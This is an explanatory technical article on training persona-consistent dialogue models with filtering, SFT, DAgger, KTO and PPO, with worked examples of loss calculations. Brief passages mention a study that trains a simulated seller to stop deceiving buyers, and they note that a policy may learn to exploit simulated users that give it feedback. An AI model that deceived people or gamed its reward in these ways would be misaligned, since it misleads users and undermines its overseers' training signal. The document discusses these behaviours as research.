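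They also prove that filtering makes the smallest change that removes all the rejected replies. They measure the change by KL divergence, which compares new probabilities q with old probabilities p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) × log(q(y)/p(y)), summed over all replies y

Suppose the model generates "Chippewa Falls" as the place where Ethan grew up with probability 0.5, "Wisconsin" with 0.3 and "Oregon" with 0.2. Filtering out Oregon raises the other two probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375, which gives a KL divergence of 0.22 from the original distribution. A model that always generated "Chippewa Falls" would be equally accurate, but its divergence would be 0.69.

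This result applies when the replies come from the current model. Filtering the persona study's mixed pool would also pull Llama towards Gemma's and Mistral's accepted lines. Even with replies from the current model, filtering is weaker than most reinforcement learning because rejected replies have no negative weight and become less likely only as the accepted ones become more likely.

### Histories that the model did not write

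During SFT, the model predicts each line from a recorded history, but in use it has written half of the history itself, including any mistakes. Wang and colleagues' main test procedure supplies the recorded history at every turn, so it cannot detect problems caused by this difference.

Mistakes can grow faster than the length of the conversation. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of contradicting its persona on each line and never recovers once it has. It will produce 0.15 wrong lines on average over five lines and 4.2 over 30, about 28 times as many in a conversation six times as long. If it always recovered immediately, the 30 lines would contain 0.3 mistakes on average. Li and colleagues cite the general result that an imitator's error can grow with the square of the length in the worst case.

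Lauffer and colleagues looked for this drift in their software agents. They converted the runs of a smaller "student" model and a stronger "expert" into numerical representations, and found that these moved further apart as the runs went on.

In the textbook case, the expert makes no mistakes, so the student never sees how to recover from one. The persona study's data contain many mistakes, but the next line often builds on the mistake, as when Ethan follows a false account of his origins with a story about rescuing a hiker. Imitating such lines teaches the model to continue an error. Abdulhai and colleagues describe imitation methods as prone to drift, but their SFT scores clearly support this only in the therapy sessions.

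An older method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", deals with unfamiliar histories by training the student on histories that its own actions produce. The student acts, an expert supplies the action it would have taken at each point, and SFT trains the student on the expert's actions. This can reduce the worst-case growth in error from quadratic to linear. Li and colleagues adapted DAgger to software agents by mixing student and expert turns, with fewer expert turns as training went on. Their models with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems in a standard test, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the best alternative they trained.

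Lauffer and colleagues used a simpler version. The student starts a task, the expert takes over at a random turn and finishes it, and the student trains only on the expert's part. On the same test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 14% more problems than one trained by ordinary imitation, and a 32-billion-parameter model solved 13% more.

A similar method for simulated patients would let the small model talk until it drifts from its persona, then have a better model write the next line. A better model may be hard to find, because even the 70-billion-parameter Llama often broke character as a patient. The better model would also need instructions to return to the persona, or it might continue the small model's false story.

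### Forgetting earlier abilities

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities unrelated to the new task, such as solving maths problems or refusing harmful requests. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average loss of 33.2 percentage points in general abilities after SFT.

Several studies attribute the problem to text from other models. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rates several of the model's own answers to the same question against each other, with SFT on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points, and a negative loss is a small improvement.

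| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss on other tasks | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Training on the model's own text was not enough to prevent forgetting. When Chen and colleagues generated answers once from the original model and trained it on the correct ones, it still forgot a great deal. When they generated new answers before each pass through the questions, as in expert iteration, two Qwen models forgot little or nothing and learned about as much as with ordinary SFT.

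Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *RL's Razor* by comparing four methods on science questions. Two methods used fresh text and two used fixed text, and one in each pair learned from bad answers as well as good ones. Both methods that used fresh text preserved more of the earlier abilities, whether or not they learned from bad answers.

The same researchers found that a model forgot more when its answers on the new task were further from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. In a small experiment with images of digits, they calculated which correct labels required the least change. A model trained with SFT on those labels forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that SFT can preserve earlier abilities if its examples are close to what the model would already write. But Chen and colleagues found that the link between KL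 divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

Style may be part of the explanation. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple mathematical model in which a teacher always gives correct answers but prefers certain wordings, such as "four" instead of "4". The paper proves that, under certain conditions, learning this preference through SFT causes errors on an earlier task, while rewarding any correct wording does not. Real language models are far more complicated, but SFT on the persona study's mixed pool does train Llama to copy the styles of two other models as well as its own.

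Self-distillation tries to turn someone else's examples into training text closer to the model's own. One copy of the model, the teacher, has the recorded answer in its prompt. Another copy, the student, writes an answer without it, and training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, report that models learn new tasks better with this method than with SFT and forget much less. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the student learned less and forgot more after SFT on such a teacher's successful outputs than after training on its own answers.

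Later experiments are less favourable to self-distillation. Zhu and colleagues found that self-distilled models usually kept their earlier abilities better than models trained with SFT, but often learned less. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to use software tools, SFT raised its accuracy from 52.6% to 66.0%, while self-distillation lowered it to 35.1%. The self-distilled model did keep its average score on earlier tasks.

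Joshi and colleagues challenge the idea that SFT has to cause forgetting. They reran several of the earlier comparisons with smaller training steps and fewer examples per step. In one test of tool use, this lowered performance on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 more points of earlier ability. In the general-knowledge test where Chen and colleagues had seen Llama forget the most, this version of SFT matched GRPO on the new task, with essentially no loss elsewhere. Chen and colleagues had also tried smaller steps, but their model then learned less. Using fewer examples per step may explain part of the difference, since the model then takes more steps in each pass through the data.

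Self-distillation kept its advantage on some tasks even when SFT used careful settings. On US bar exam questions, the best compromise for SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Self-distillation also worked well across a wider range of settings. The evidence therefore supports a modest advantage for fresh text, but much of the large loss in the earlier studies came from how they ran SFT.

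None of these experiments involved simulated patients or students. The persona study offers some indirect evidence about whether SFT does lasting damage, because its PPO model had gone through SFT first. That model won 22.5% of comparisons with a reference model in a test of general instruction-following that adjusts for reply length, while the original Llama won 22.9%. Any damage from SFT therefore had little visible effect on the final model's score in this test.

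Developers can check for forgetting with a few tests. Joshi and colleagues found that three tests, covering general knowledge, maths and the refusal of harmful requests, led them to the same training settings as their full set of nine. For a dialogue model, some of the tests should require written answers, because most of the losses Joshi and colleagues observed were in generating text rather than answering multiple-choice questions.

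## KTO: learning from good and bad labels

SFT can only deal with a bad line by leaving it out. One alternative is to reverse the SFT loss for bad lines, so that training lowers their probability while raising that of good ones. But the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training would keep pushing the same lines down long after the model had stopped producing them. *KTO*, by Ethayarajh and colleagues, tests a variant of the method that amounts to this. The variant's accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, was 6.1%, compared with 52.6% for standard KTO.

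The standard version uses a loss that levels off. Its shape comes from research on how people judge gambles.

### Gains, losses and a reference point

Suppose a bet offers an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100. It pays $60 on average, but most people would give it up for a much smaller certain sum, as Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh note in *Humanline* (2025). Prospect theory, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, explains this with a value function. People compare each outcome z with a reference point z₀, such as the money they have now:

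v(z) = (z − z₀)^α if z is at least z₀

v(z) = −λ × (z₀ − z)^α if z is below z₀

In experiments with people, the median values were 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ. With these values, winning $100 is worth 57.5 and losing $100 is worth −129.5, so the loss counts for more than twice as much. Because α is below 1, a second $100 also adds less value than the first. The bet is worth 0.8 × 57.5 − 0.2 × 129.5 = 20.1, the same as getting about $30 for certain.

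KTO measures gains and losses as changes in a line's probability instead of in dollars. It keeps the reference point and the flattening curve, but its default settings give gains and losses equal weight. The link to psychology is therefore loose, and Ethayarajh and colleagues write that people almost certainly judge text by a different function from the one they use for money.

### From log-ratio to loss

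For a line y and an input x, which contains the persona and the conversation so far, the first step is to compare the policy with the reference model:

r = log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

A log-ratio of 3 means the policy gives the line about 20 times the probability that the reference model does. Before training, the two models are identical, so r is 0 for every line.

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own replies. Calculating it properly would mean generating new replies at every step. KTO instead pairs each input in a batch with the reply to a different input, and averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs:

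ẑ₀ = max(0, (1/m) × Σ log(π_θ(y_j | x_i) / π_ref(y_j | x_i))), summed over the m inputs x_i, where y_j is the reply to the next input

The matching replies would give a distorted average because many datasets contain replies that someone chose for being especially good or bad. The mismatched pairs also give a biased estimate, but it takes little compute.

Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the manual for an open-source implementation, recommends at least four examples per step to avoid a poor estimate. The program also takes examples in their stored order, so if a dataset stores a patient's lines one after another, the "mismatched" reply may come from the same conversation. Developers should therefore shuffle the examples first.

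Next, the sigmoid function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) turns the distance from the reference point into a value between 0 and 1:

v = λ_D × σ(β × (r − ẑ₀)) for a desirable line

v = λ_U × σ(β × (ẑ₀ − r)) for an undesirable line

The setting β controls how quickly the curve flattens, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights for desirable and undesirable lines. The loss is λ_D − v for a desirable line and λ_U − v for an undesirable one. Training minimises the average loss over all lines.

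### One good line and one bad line

Suppose the dataset contains a good and a bad answer to the question Alexandra asks Ethan, the brewery worker from Wisconsin. In the good answer he grew up in Chippewa Falls, and in the bad one he comes from the Pacific Northwest. Training has been running for a while, β is 0.1 and both weights are 1. The batch has four examples, and the log-ratios of the mismatched pairs are 1.5, 0.2, 1.8 and 0.5, so ẑ₀ is 1.

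| | Chippewa Falls (desirable) | Pacific Northwest (undesirable) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −14 | −12 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −11 | −10 |
| Log-ratio r | 3 | 2 |
| Distance from ẑ₀ in the right direction | 2 | −1 |
| Value, σ(0.1 × distance) | 0.550 | 0.475 |
| Loss | 0.450 | 0.525 |

Every line starts with a loss of 0.5. The probabilities of the good line and the bad line have both risen by more than those of the mismatched replies, which has lowered the good line's loss and raised the bad line's.

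The strength of the next update is λ × β × σ × (1 − σ), which is about 0.025 for both lines. KTO therefore raises the probability of the good line about as strongly as it lowers the probability of the bad line.

KTO treats the reference point, ẑ₀, as a constant when calculating each update, so it affects how strongly an example pushes the model but not in which direction. This makes one explanation from Ethayarajh and colleagues less convincing. They suggest that if the policy raises a good line's probability in a crude way, the reference point rises too, which forces the model to learn what makes the line good. The loss may stay the same in that case, but nothing in the update discourages the crude change. The reference point still helped in their tests. Removing it lowered accuracy by 4.0 percentage points on grade-school maths and by 3.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, though scores for general knowledge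 and programming hardly changed.

### What the labels have to carry

KTO assumes that a yes-or-no label contains enough information to learn from. The label applies to the whole line, so if Ethan gives a warm, natural answer that is labeled bad because of one wrong place name, training lowers the probability of the good words along with the bad ones. The model can learn to distinguish them only from other examples.

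A single yes-or-no verdict from the judge can serve directly as a KTO label, but a developer who averages several verdicts has to round the result, which loses information. Suppose a judge scores each line five times and three lines average 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. After rounding, the first is labeled undesirable and the other two desirable. The lines at 0.4 and 0.6 push the model in opposite directions even though they differ by only one verdict, while the lines at 0.6 and 1.0 differ by two verdicts and get the same label.

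Rounding the score of a whole conversation is worse. Ethan's 0.6 would become a 1, and his false account of the Pacific Northwest would count as a good example. Deborah, the community liaison who copied her partner's lines, scored 0.4, so the two lines the judge accepted would count as bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving more weight to examples whose scores are far from the threshold. With a weight of |2s − 1| for a score of s, the lines at 0.4 and 0.6 would each count a fifth as much as the line at 1.0.

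KTO can learn from single replies, but the usual alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs two replies to the same input because it trains the model to widen the gap between the log-ratios of a better and a worse reply. To test whether KTO benefits from such pairs when the data contains them, Ethayarajh and colleagues used it to train the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on only one reply per input, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's replies to the dataset's own answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO on the full data. The margins of error, about 3.6 points each, overlap, so the result shows that KTO can manage without pairs, but not that it beats DPO with less data.

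When labels are unpaired, however, a model could reduce its loss partly by avoiding one source model's style, without getting better at following the persona. If the three source models contributed equally to the persona study's lessons, Gemma wrote 52% of the students' bad lines but only 25% of the good ones. Pairing replies from the same model to the same input would rule out this shortcut.

KTO can also train on off-policy text, because the loss needs only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to a line, whoever wrote it. But lowering the probability of a mistake the policy would never make helps little, and mistakes it starts making during training have no labels.

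### Weighting good lines against bad ones

The last assumption is that the weights suit the mix of labels. If n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable lines, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights for which

(λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U) is between 1 and 3/2.

This range comes from experiments. In tests on imbalanced data, a ratio of 4:3 worked best for one collection of datasets and 1:1 for another. Hugging Face gives a narrower range, from 1:1 to 4:3.

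If the three source models contributed equally, 1,000 student lines from the persona study's lessons would include 688 consistent and 312 inconsistent ones. With both weights at their default of 1, the ratio is 2.2, well outside both ranges. If λ_D stays at 1, λ_U should be between 688/(312 × 1.5) = 1.47 and 688/312 = 2.21.

The weights also determine how KTO treats lines that the judge accepts only sometimes. Suppose a line appears many times in the data and a share p of its copies are labelled desirable. The pushes up and down cancel when p × λ_D = (1 − p) × λ_U, which gives the last column of this table.

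| Ratio of weighted good to weighted bad lines | λ_D | λ_U | Share of good labels needed for the line to become more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (default weights) | 1 | 1 | Over 50% |
| 3:2 | 1 | 1.47 | Over 60% |
| 4:3 | 1 | 1.65 | Over 62% |
| 1:1 | 1 | 2.21 | Over 69% |

A kind of line that the judge accepts 55% of the time is worse than the average line in the data. The default weights would still make it more common, while all the recommended weights would make it rarer.

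Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest going further by giving bad examples more total weight than good ones when avoiding harm matters most, as with toxic language. This could also suit simulated patients, since a single contradiction can spoil a long conversation. The weights need recalculating for each scenario. In the chats, where about 81.5% of lines pass, λ_U would have to be between 2.9 and 4.4.

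### Why extreme examples stop counting

The sigmoid is steepest at the reference point and flattens on both sides, so a line whose log-ratio is far from ẑ₀ has little effect on the model. The table gives the strength of an update as a percentage of its strength at the reference point.

| β | 10 from ẑ₀ | 30 from ẑ₀ | 60 from ẑ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 98% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 18% | 1% |
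| 0.5 | 3% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Long lines reach these distances sooner because their log-ratios add up over more tokens. A 60-token line reaches 30 with an average change of only 0.5 per token.

KTO's loss flattens on both sides, which helps with wrong labels. In the persona study's lesson on Zeus, the judge marked three good lines as contradictions. If the other examples make such lines much more likely, their log-ratios move far above the reference point, where the wrong labels have little effect on training. DPO's loss flattens on only one side, so the examples that the model fits worst continue to affect training strongly. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave KTO a curve of that kind, accuracy fell by 11.0 points on grade-school maths and by 9.4 on BIG-Bench Hard.

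This protection is missing at the start of training, when every log-ratio is 0 and a wrong label counts as much as a right one. It also depends on the wrong labels being a scattered minority. If a judge regularly confuses YES and NO, the policy will move in the wrong direction and the correct labels will have less influence.

Correct labels can also have little effect when a line is unusual. Suppose one patient's persona is written to hide her grief behind jokes. Most patients who joke with the therapist are out of character, so their lines are labelled undesirable, and training makes joking less likely for every patient. This patient's jokes may then fall so far below the reference point that labelling them desirable changes almost nothing. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO can fail to learn hard but important examples, and recommend a lower β and more passes through the data.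 The lower β keeps the updates strong, but it also lets the policy move further from the reference model.

The same paper proves that when most people prefer one of two replies and the rest prefer the other, the ideal KTO policy with equal weights always gives the majority's choice. It also proves that the ideal DPO policy can favour the minority's choice if the reference model gives that reply a much higher probability. KTO's behaviour is usually better when the disagreement is noise. But a simulated patient could reasonably answer in several ways, so always giving the most popular reply would be unrealistic.

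### The original experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues first tested KTO on models that are now several generations old, Pythia (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and the first Llama (7 to 30 billion). They trained the models on a mixture of three human preference datasets, splitting each pair into one desirable and one undesirable reply for KTO. GPT-4 then compared the models' replies with answers from the datasets.

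Before designing KTO, its developers tested a simplified form of PPO that used only recorded replies, with a reward of +1 for the preferred reply and −1 for the other. This offline PPO did about as well as DPO on every model except the 30-billion-parameter Llama, though it was sensitive to its settings. The result suggested that yes-or-no labels might be enough. It is little evidence about ordinary PPO, which learns from replies the model generates during training.

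After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every model size. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. The choice of method generally mattered little for small models. In the experiments before KTO, methods such as DPO and offline PPO hardly improved on SFT alone in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

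A later test used a version of Mistral 7B that had already gone through SFT on conversations:

| Test | SFT only | With DPO | With KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 |
| General knowledge | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 |
| Programming | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 |
| Questions in several languages | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 |

KTO's advantage came mainly from two tests, and it lost about five points on questions in several languages.

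The evidence most relevant to dialogue comes from a human evaluation in which raters read conversations between a user and an assistant, then chose between a model's next reply and the one in the dataset. They preferred the KTO model's reply 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1%, with 214 comparisons for each. GPT-4's judgments showed a smaller difference, 65.2% against 60.0%, and matched the human raters' choices only about two thirds of the time. The human evaluation covered one reply at a time, so it could not show whether a model would stay in character over 30 lines of its own.

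### Can KTO replace SFT?

KTO alone worked about as well as SFT followed by KTO on the Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters. Models trained with DPO but without SFT wrote much longer replies and often went on to write an entire conversation, including the user's side.

*KTO* reports less clear results for newer models alongside its recommended settings. Skipping SFT slightly raised Llama 3 8B's win rate in a test of following instructions, from 10.6% to 11.3%, but made it slightly worse at maths. For the smaller Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, skipping SFT raised the win rate from 13.0% to 16.6% but lowered accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard from 32.4% to 20.4%.

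Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, compared KTO with three methods that learn from pairs, using versions of Mistral 7B. They used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores replies to two-turn conversations from 0 to 10. When training started from a model with no fine-tuning, KTO scored about as well as SFT, while DPO did worse.

Saeidi and colleagues also started from a model that already followed instructions, as Abdulhai and colleagues did with Llama in the persona study. In this test, KTO averaged 7.51 and SFT 7.47. SFT scored higher on the first turn (7.78 against 7.66) and KTO on the second (7.36 against 7.16). These differences are small, and SFT and KTO were trained on different datasets, so the methods may not be the cause. Saeidi and colleagues also call KTO the best method in this test, but IPO, a relative of DPO, has a higher average in their table, at 7.60.

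In the persona study by Abdulhai and colleagues, where KTO scored poorly, KTO's reference model had already learned to imitate bad lines during SFT. If SFT had raised a bad line's log-probability by 10, KTO would have to lower that line's log-ratio to −10 just to undo the change. Applying KTO directly to the instruction-tuned Llama, or first running SFT on only the good lines, would avoid this problem.

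### Fresh replies and *Humanline*

Liu and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original KTO paper, compared KTO on fixed replies with a version that generates new replies during training. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, and a separate copy of the same model wrote the fixed replies.

In the online version, the policy writes eight replies to each of 1,024 prompts, and a reward model scores them. The best reply to each prompt counts as desirable and the worst as undesirable, unless their scores are almost equal. This worked better than labelling replies by fixed score thresholds, and it gives equal numbers of good and bad examples, written by the same model for the same prompts. The policy trains on these examples, then writes replies to the next 1,024 prompts. A developer could get the feedback from simulated users instead, but the policy may then learn to exploit them.

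| Version of KTO | Win rate, adjusted for length | Unadjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed replies | 17.40% | 14.13% |
| Fixed replies, humanline | 22.19% | 14.70% |
| Fresh replies | 22.45% | 19.47% |
| Fresh replies, humanline | 22.79% | 18.78% |

The fixed replies came from a copy of the starting model, so they were close to on-policy when training began. Training on fresh replies still worked better, which suggests that even a model's own text becomes less useful as the model changes.

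Liu and colleagues explain the advantage with a part of prospect theory that KTO leaves out. People overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate the chance of ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues argue that fresh replies are closer than fixed ones to what people think a model is likely to produce. They also prove that PPO's limit on the size of updates is a special case of this kind of distortion. They assume that people perceive the probabilities of text the same way they perceive the odds of winning money. They acknowledge that this may not be true, and their experiments measure models rather than people's perceptions.

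The practical changes can work even if the psychology is wrong. The "humanline" versions in the table regularly replace the reference model with the policy from one step earlier. They also clip each token's log-ratio to between −1.5 and 1.5 before calculating the loss. Updating the reference model accounts for most of the improvement, possibly because it keeps log-ratios small, so fewer examples reach the flat parts of the curve. But the reference model then no longer ties the policy to its starting point, which makes tests for forgetting more important.

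KTO's improvement on fixed replies depends on the measure used. The adjusted win rate rose by almost five points, but the unadjusted rate rose by only 0.6, and the replies became 15% shorter. When Gemma 2 9B had written the fixed replies, the two rates rose by 4.1 and 5.0 points.

Fixed replies also have to be reasonably probable under the model being trained. Liu and colleagues sorted the data by the average log-probability per token that the model gave each reply before training. A model trained with DPO on the lowest quarter (below −0.36) did significantly worse than one trained on the rest. In the persona study, where Llama learned partly from Gemma's and Mistral's lines, the same calculation would show which lines were too far from Llama's own writing. It requires only one pass through the data before training.

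## PPO: learning from scores on fresh conversations

PPO requires fresh replies, while KTO can be adapted to use them. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI developed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). They wanted to take several training steps on each batch of experience, but with the standard method this often led to destructively large changes in the policy. PPO removes the incentive for such changes.

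### One training cycle

For a model that plays patients, one cycle has four steps:

1. The current policy plays the patient and a fixed model plays the therapist, until they have produced a batch of conversations.
2. The judge scores each of the patient's lines.
3. A value model, which is a second network, predicts how much reward will follow from each point in a conversation. The difference between the actual and the predicted reward is the advantage.
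4. Training makes lines with a positive advantage more likely and lines with a negative advantage less likely. It also adjusts the value model to reduce the squared error of its predictions.

The updated policy then writes the conversations for the next cycle.

If only a line's own score matters, the advantage is

A = r − V(s)

where r is the score and V(s) is the value model's prediction for the situation s. Suppose V(s) is 0.6 when Alexandra asks Ethan, the brewery worker from Wisconsin, what brings him to the area. A reply that passes the judge has an advantage of 0.4, and one that fails has −0.6. If the policy later passes 95% of the time and the value model has kept up, a pass has an advantage of only 0.05 and a failure has −0.95. A single failure then counts 19 times as much as a single pass.

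### One clipped update

PPO measures how far the policy has moved since it wrote the batch with a probability ratio:

ρ = π_θ(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

Here a is the text the policy wrote and π_old is the policy that wrote it. The old policy changes with every cycle, unlike the reference model, which stays frozen. Training maximises the average of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. A common setting for ε is 0.2, which gives limits of 0.8 and 1.2.

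Suppose Ethan's line begins "I grew up in", and the policy gives Wisconsin a probability of 0.5, Oregon 0.3 and Minnesota 0.2. One reply continues with Wisconsin and has an advantage of 0.4, and another continues with Oregon and has an advantage of −0.6. Both ratios start at 1, so the first step is an SFT step on each reply, multiplied by its advantage. The Wisconsin reply changes the three tokens' scores by 0.4 × (+0.5, −0.3, −0.2), and the Oregon reply changes them by −0.6 × (−0.5, +0.7, −0.2). The changes add up to +0.50 for Wisconsin, −0.54 for Oregon and +0.04 for Minnesota. The table shows the effect of training with a step size of 0.5.

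| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Ratio for Wisconsin | 1 | 1.19 | 1.26 |
| Probability of Oregon | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Ratio for Oregon | 1 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Replies that affect the next step | Both | Wisconsin only | Neither |

After the first step, the Oregon reply contributes the smaller of 0.71 × −0.6 = −0.43 and 0.8 × −0.6 = −0.48. The smaller is −0.48, which doesn't depend on the policy, so the reply has no further effect. The Wisconsin reply passes its limit one step later, so a third step on these two replies would change nothing.

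A token's probability can still change after clipping stops its reply from counting. Oregon became less likely in the second step because raising Wisconsin takes probability from the other tokens. Clipping also stops a reply from counting only when the probability has already moved far enough in the direction the reply pushes it. If updates on other conversations had raised Oregon to 0.39, the ratio would be 1.3, and the minimum would be the unclipped −0.78 instead of the clipped −0.72, so the reply would continue to push Oregon down.

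Schulman and colleagues tested the idea on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1. Clipping with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without any limit, the average was −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task. The policies were tiny networks with two layers of 64 units, so the exact scores are weak evidence about language models.

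How much clipping matters depends on how many updates a developer makes from each batch. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) makes a single pass over each batch and notes that the ratio is then exactly 1 at the first step. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which trains a simulated house seller to stop misleading buyers, also makes one pass, but it splits each batch of 1,024 samples into eight updates of 128. Clipping can affect the last seven.

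### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Clipping limits each cycle, but many small changes can still take the policy a long way from where it began. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score r of a reply y:

R = r − β × log(π_θ(y | s) / π_ref(y | s))

The logarithm's average over the policy's own replies is the KL divergence from the reference model. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead includes this divergence in the training objective as a penalty weighted by β, which serves the same purpose. The original PPO paper also tried a KL penalty, but it used the divergence from the previous policy and worked less well than clipping.

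The deception study started with β at 0.01. At that setting, a reply that has become 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model has a log-ratio of 10, so it loses 0.1 from its score. This penalty is small compared with the 1 point gained by raising a score from 0 to 1.

The formula for the ideal policy makes the effect clearer. For single replies, the policy with the highest average R gives each reply a probability proportional to

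π_ref(y | s) × e^(r/β)

With β at 0.01, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each passing reply by e^100 and of each failing reply by 1, before normalising. It would almost never fail, and it would keep the passing replies in the same proportions as the reference model. This is nearly the distribution that filtering produces, which Shenfeld and colleagues showed to be the smallest change that removes the failures. The penalty therefore does little to preserve failing replies, but it favours keeping the variety among passing ones. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, and the policy can lose variety during training.

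When PPO follows SFT, the reference model is normally the SFT model, which may have learned to imitate bad lines. A weak penalty for departing from the reference model makes it easier for PPO to unlearn them.

### Credit for earlier lines

Many uses of PPO with language models involve one prompt and one reply. Abdulhai and colleagues treat a whole line of a conversation as one action and the full history as the state, so every line changes the state in which the policy chooses the next one.

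An advantage based only on a line's own score ignores this effect. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, describe the usual solution. They train models to pursue a goal in conversation without damaging the relationship, for example by getting a friend to take faster turns at a board game. The first step is to calculate the surprise at each line t:

δ_t = r_t + γ × V(s_t+1) − V(s_t)

V now predicts the total reward from this line to the end of the conversation. The discount γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The advantage then adds up the surprises from line t onwards:

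A_t = δ_t + γλ × δ_t+1 + (γλ)² × δ_t+2 + …

The setting λ controls how much later surprises count, and *SocialRL* uses 0.95. All tokens in a line share its advantage.

Nora, the retired nurse from the earlier example, lives alone and is afraid of flying. She tells the therapist that her sister in Lisbon has invited her to stay. When the therapist asks about the invitation, Nora says she would love to go and often thinks about her last visit. The therapist asks how she travelled, and Nora says she enjoyed the flight, as she always does. The judge passes Nora's first two lines and rejects the third. In this table, γ and λ are both 1.

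| Nora's line | Score | Predicted total from here on | Advantage from own score only | Advantage with later lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The invitation to Lisbon | 1 | 2.4 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| 2. The last visit | 1 | 1.2 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| 3. The pleasant flight | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

For the fourth column, suppose the value model gives the three lines an 80%, 90% and 30% chance of passing. The first line passes, which is better than the predicted 80%, so training on its own score alone would make it more likely. For the last column, the surprises are 1 + 1.2 − 2.4 = −0.2, 1 + 0.3 − 1.2 = +0.1 and 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. The first line's advantage is their sum, −0.4. This is the lowest advantage of the three lines because the prediction of 2.4 was made before the mention of Lisbon turned the conversation towards travel.

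This credit depends on the value model having learned from many conversations that such remarks often lead to contradictions. Even accurate credit can have an unwanted effect. A good simulated patient would mention the invitation and then admit that she is too frightened to fly. PPO might find that reply, but it could also teach the model to avoid talking about distant relatives, which would be just as consistent but much less useful to a trainee therapist.

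The link between early lines and late surprises weakens in long conversations. With γ at 1 and λ at 0.95, a surprise at a speaker's 30th line reaches the first line at 23% of its strength. Lowering γ to 0.95 as well would reduce that to 5%.

### A score for every turn or one at the end

The persona study scores every line, while the deception study calculates a single reward when the conversation ends. They differ partly because of what each study measures. A judge can compare one line with a persona, but a seller can mislead a buyer through several statements that are each defensible, or by leaving something out.

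In theory, the timing of the scores need not matter. If Nora received only her average score of 0.67 at the end, and the value model predicted that average accurately at each point, her three advantages would be −0.13, −0.07 and −0.10, which are the values in the table's last column divided by three. In practice, an end score makes the value model harder to train, because it has to learn from many finished conversations which lines affected the score.

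The deception study could have scored each turn. It measures belief misalignment by comparing the listener's beliefs with the truth before and after the conversation. Suppose a buyer is wrong about two features of a house at the start, three after the seller's first reply, three after the second and one after the third. The changes are +1, 0 and −2, which add up to the overall change of −1. The study also divides this by the number of replies. Abdulhai and colleagues prove that adding up the changes always gives the same result as comparing the start with the end, and they prefer the single comparison because it takes less compute. However, it shows only that the buyer left better informed, while the separate changes would show that the first reply was misleading.

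In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to comfort a simulated user over at most 10 turns. DeepSeek-V3 played the user and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each reply. The final score was the reward for the whole conversation. The model's average score on the same kind of conversation rose from 13.3 to 79.2, so a single score at the end can be enough when conversations are short.

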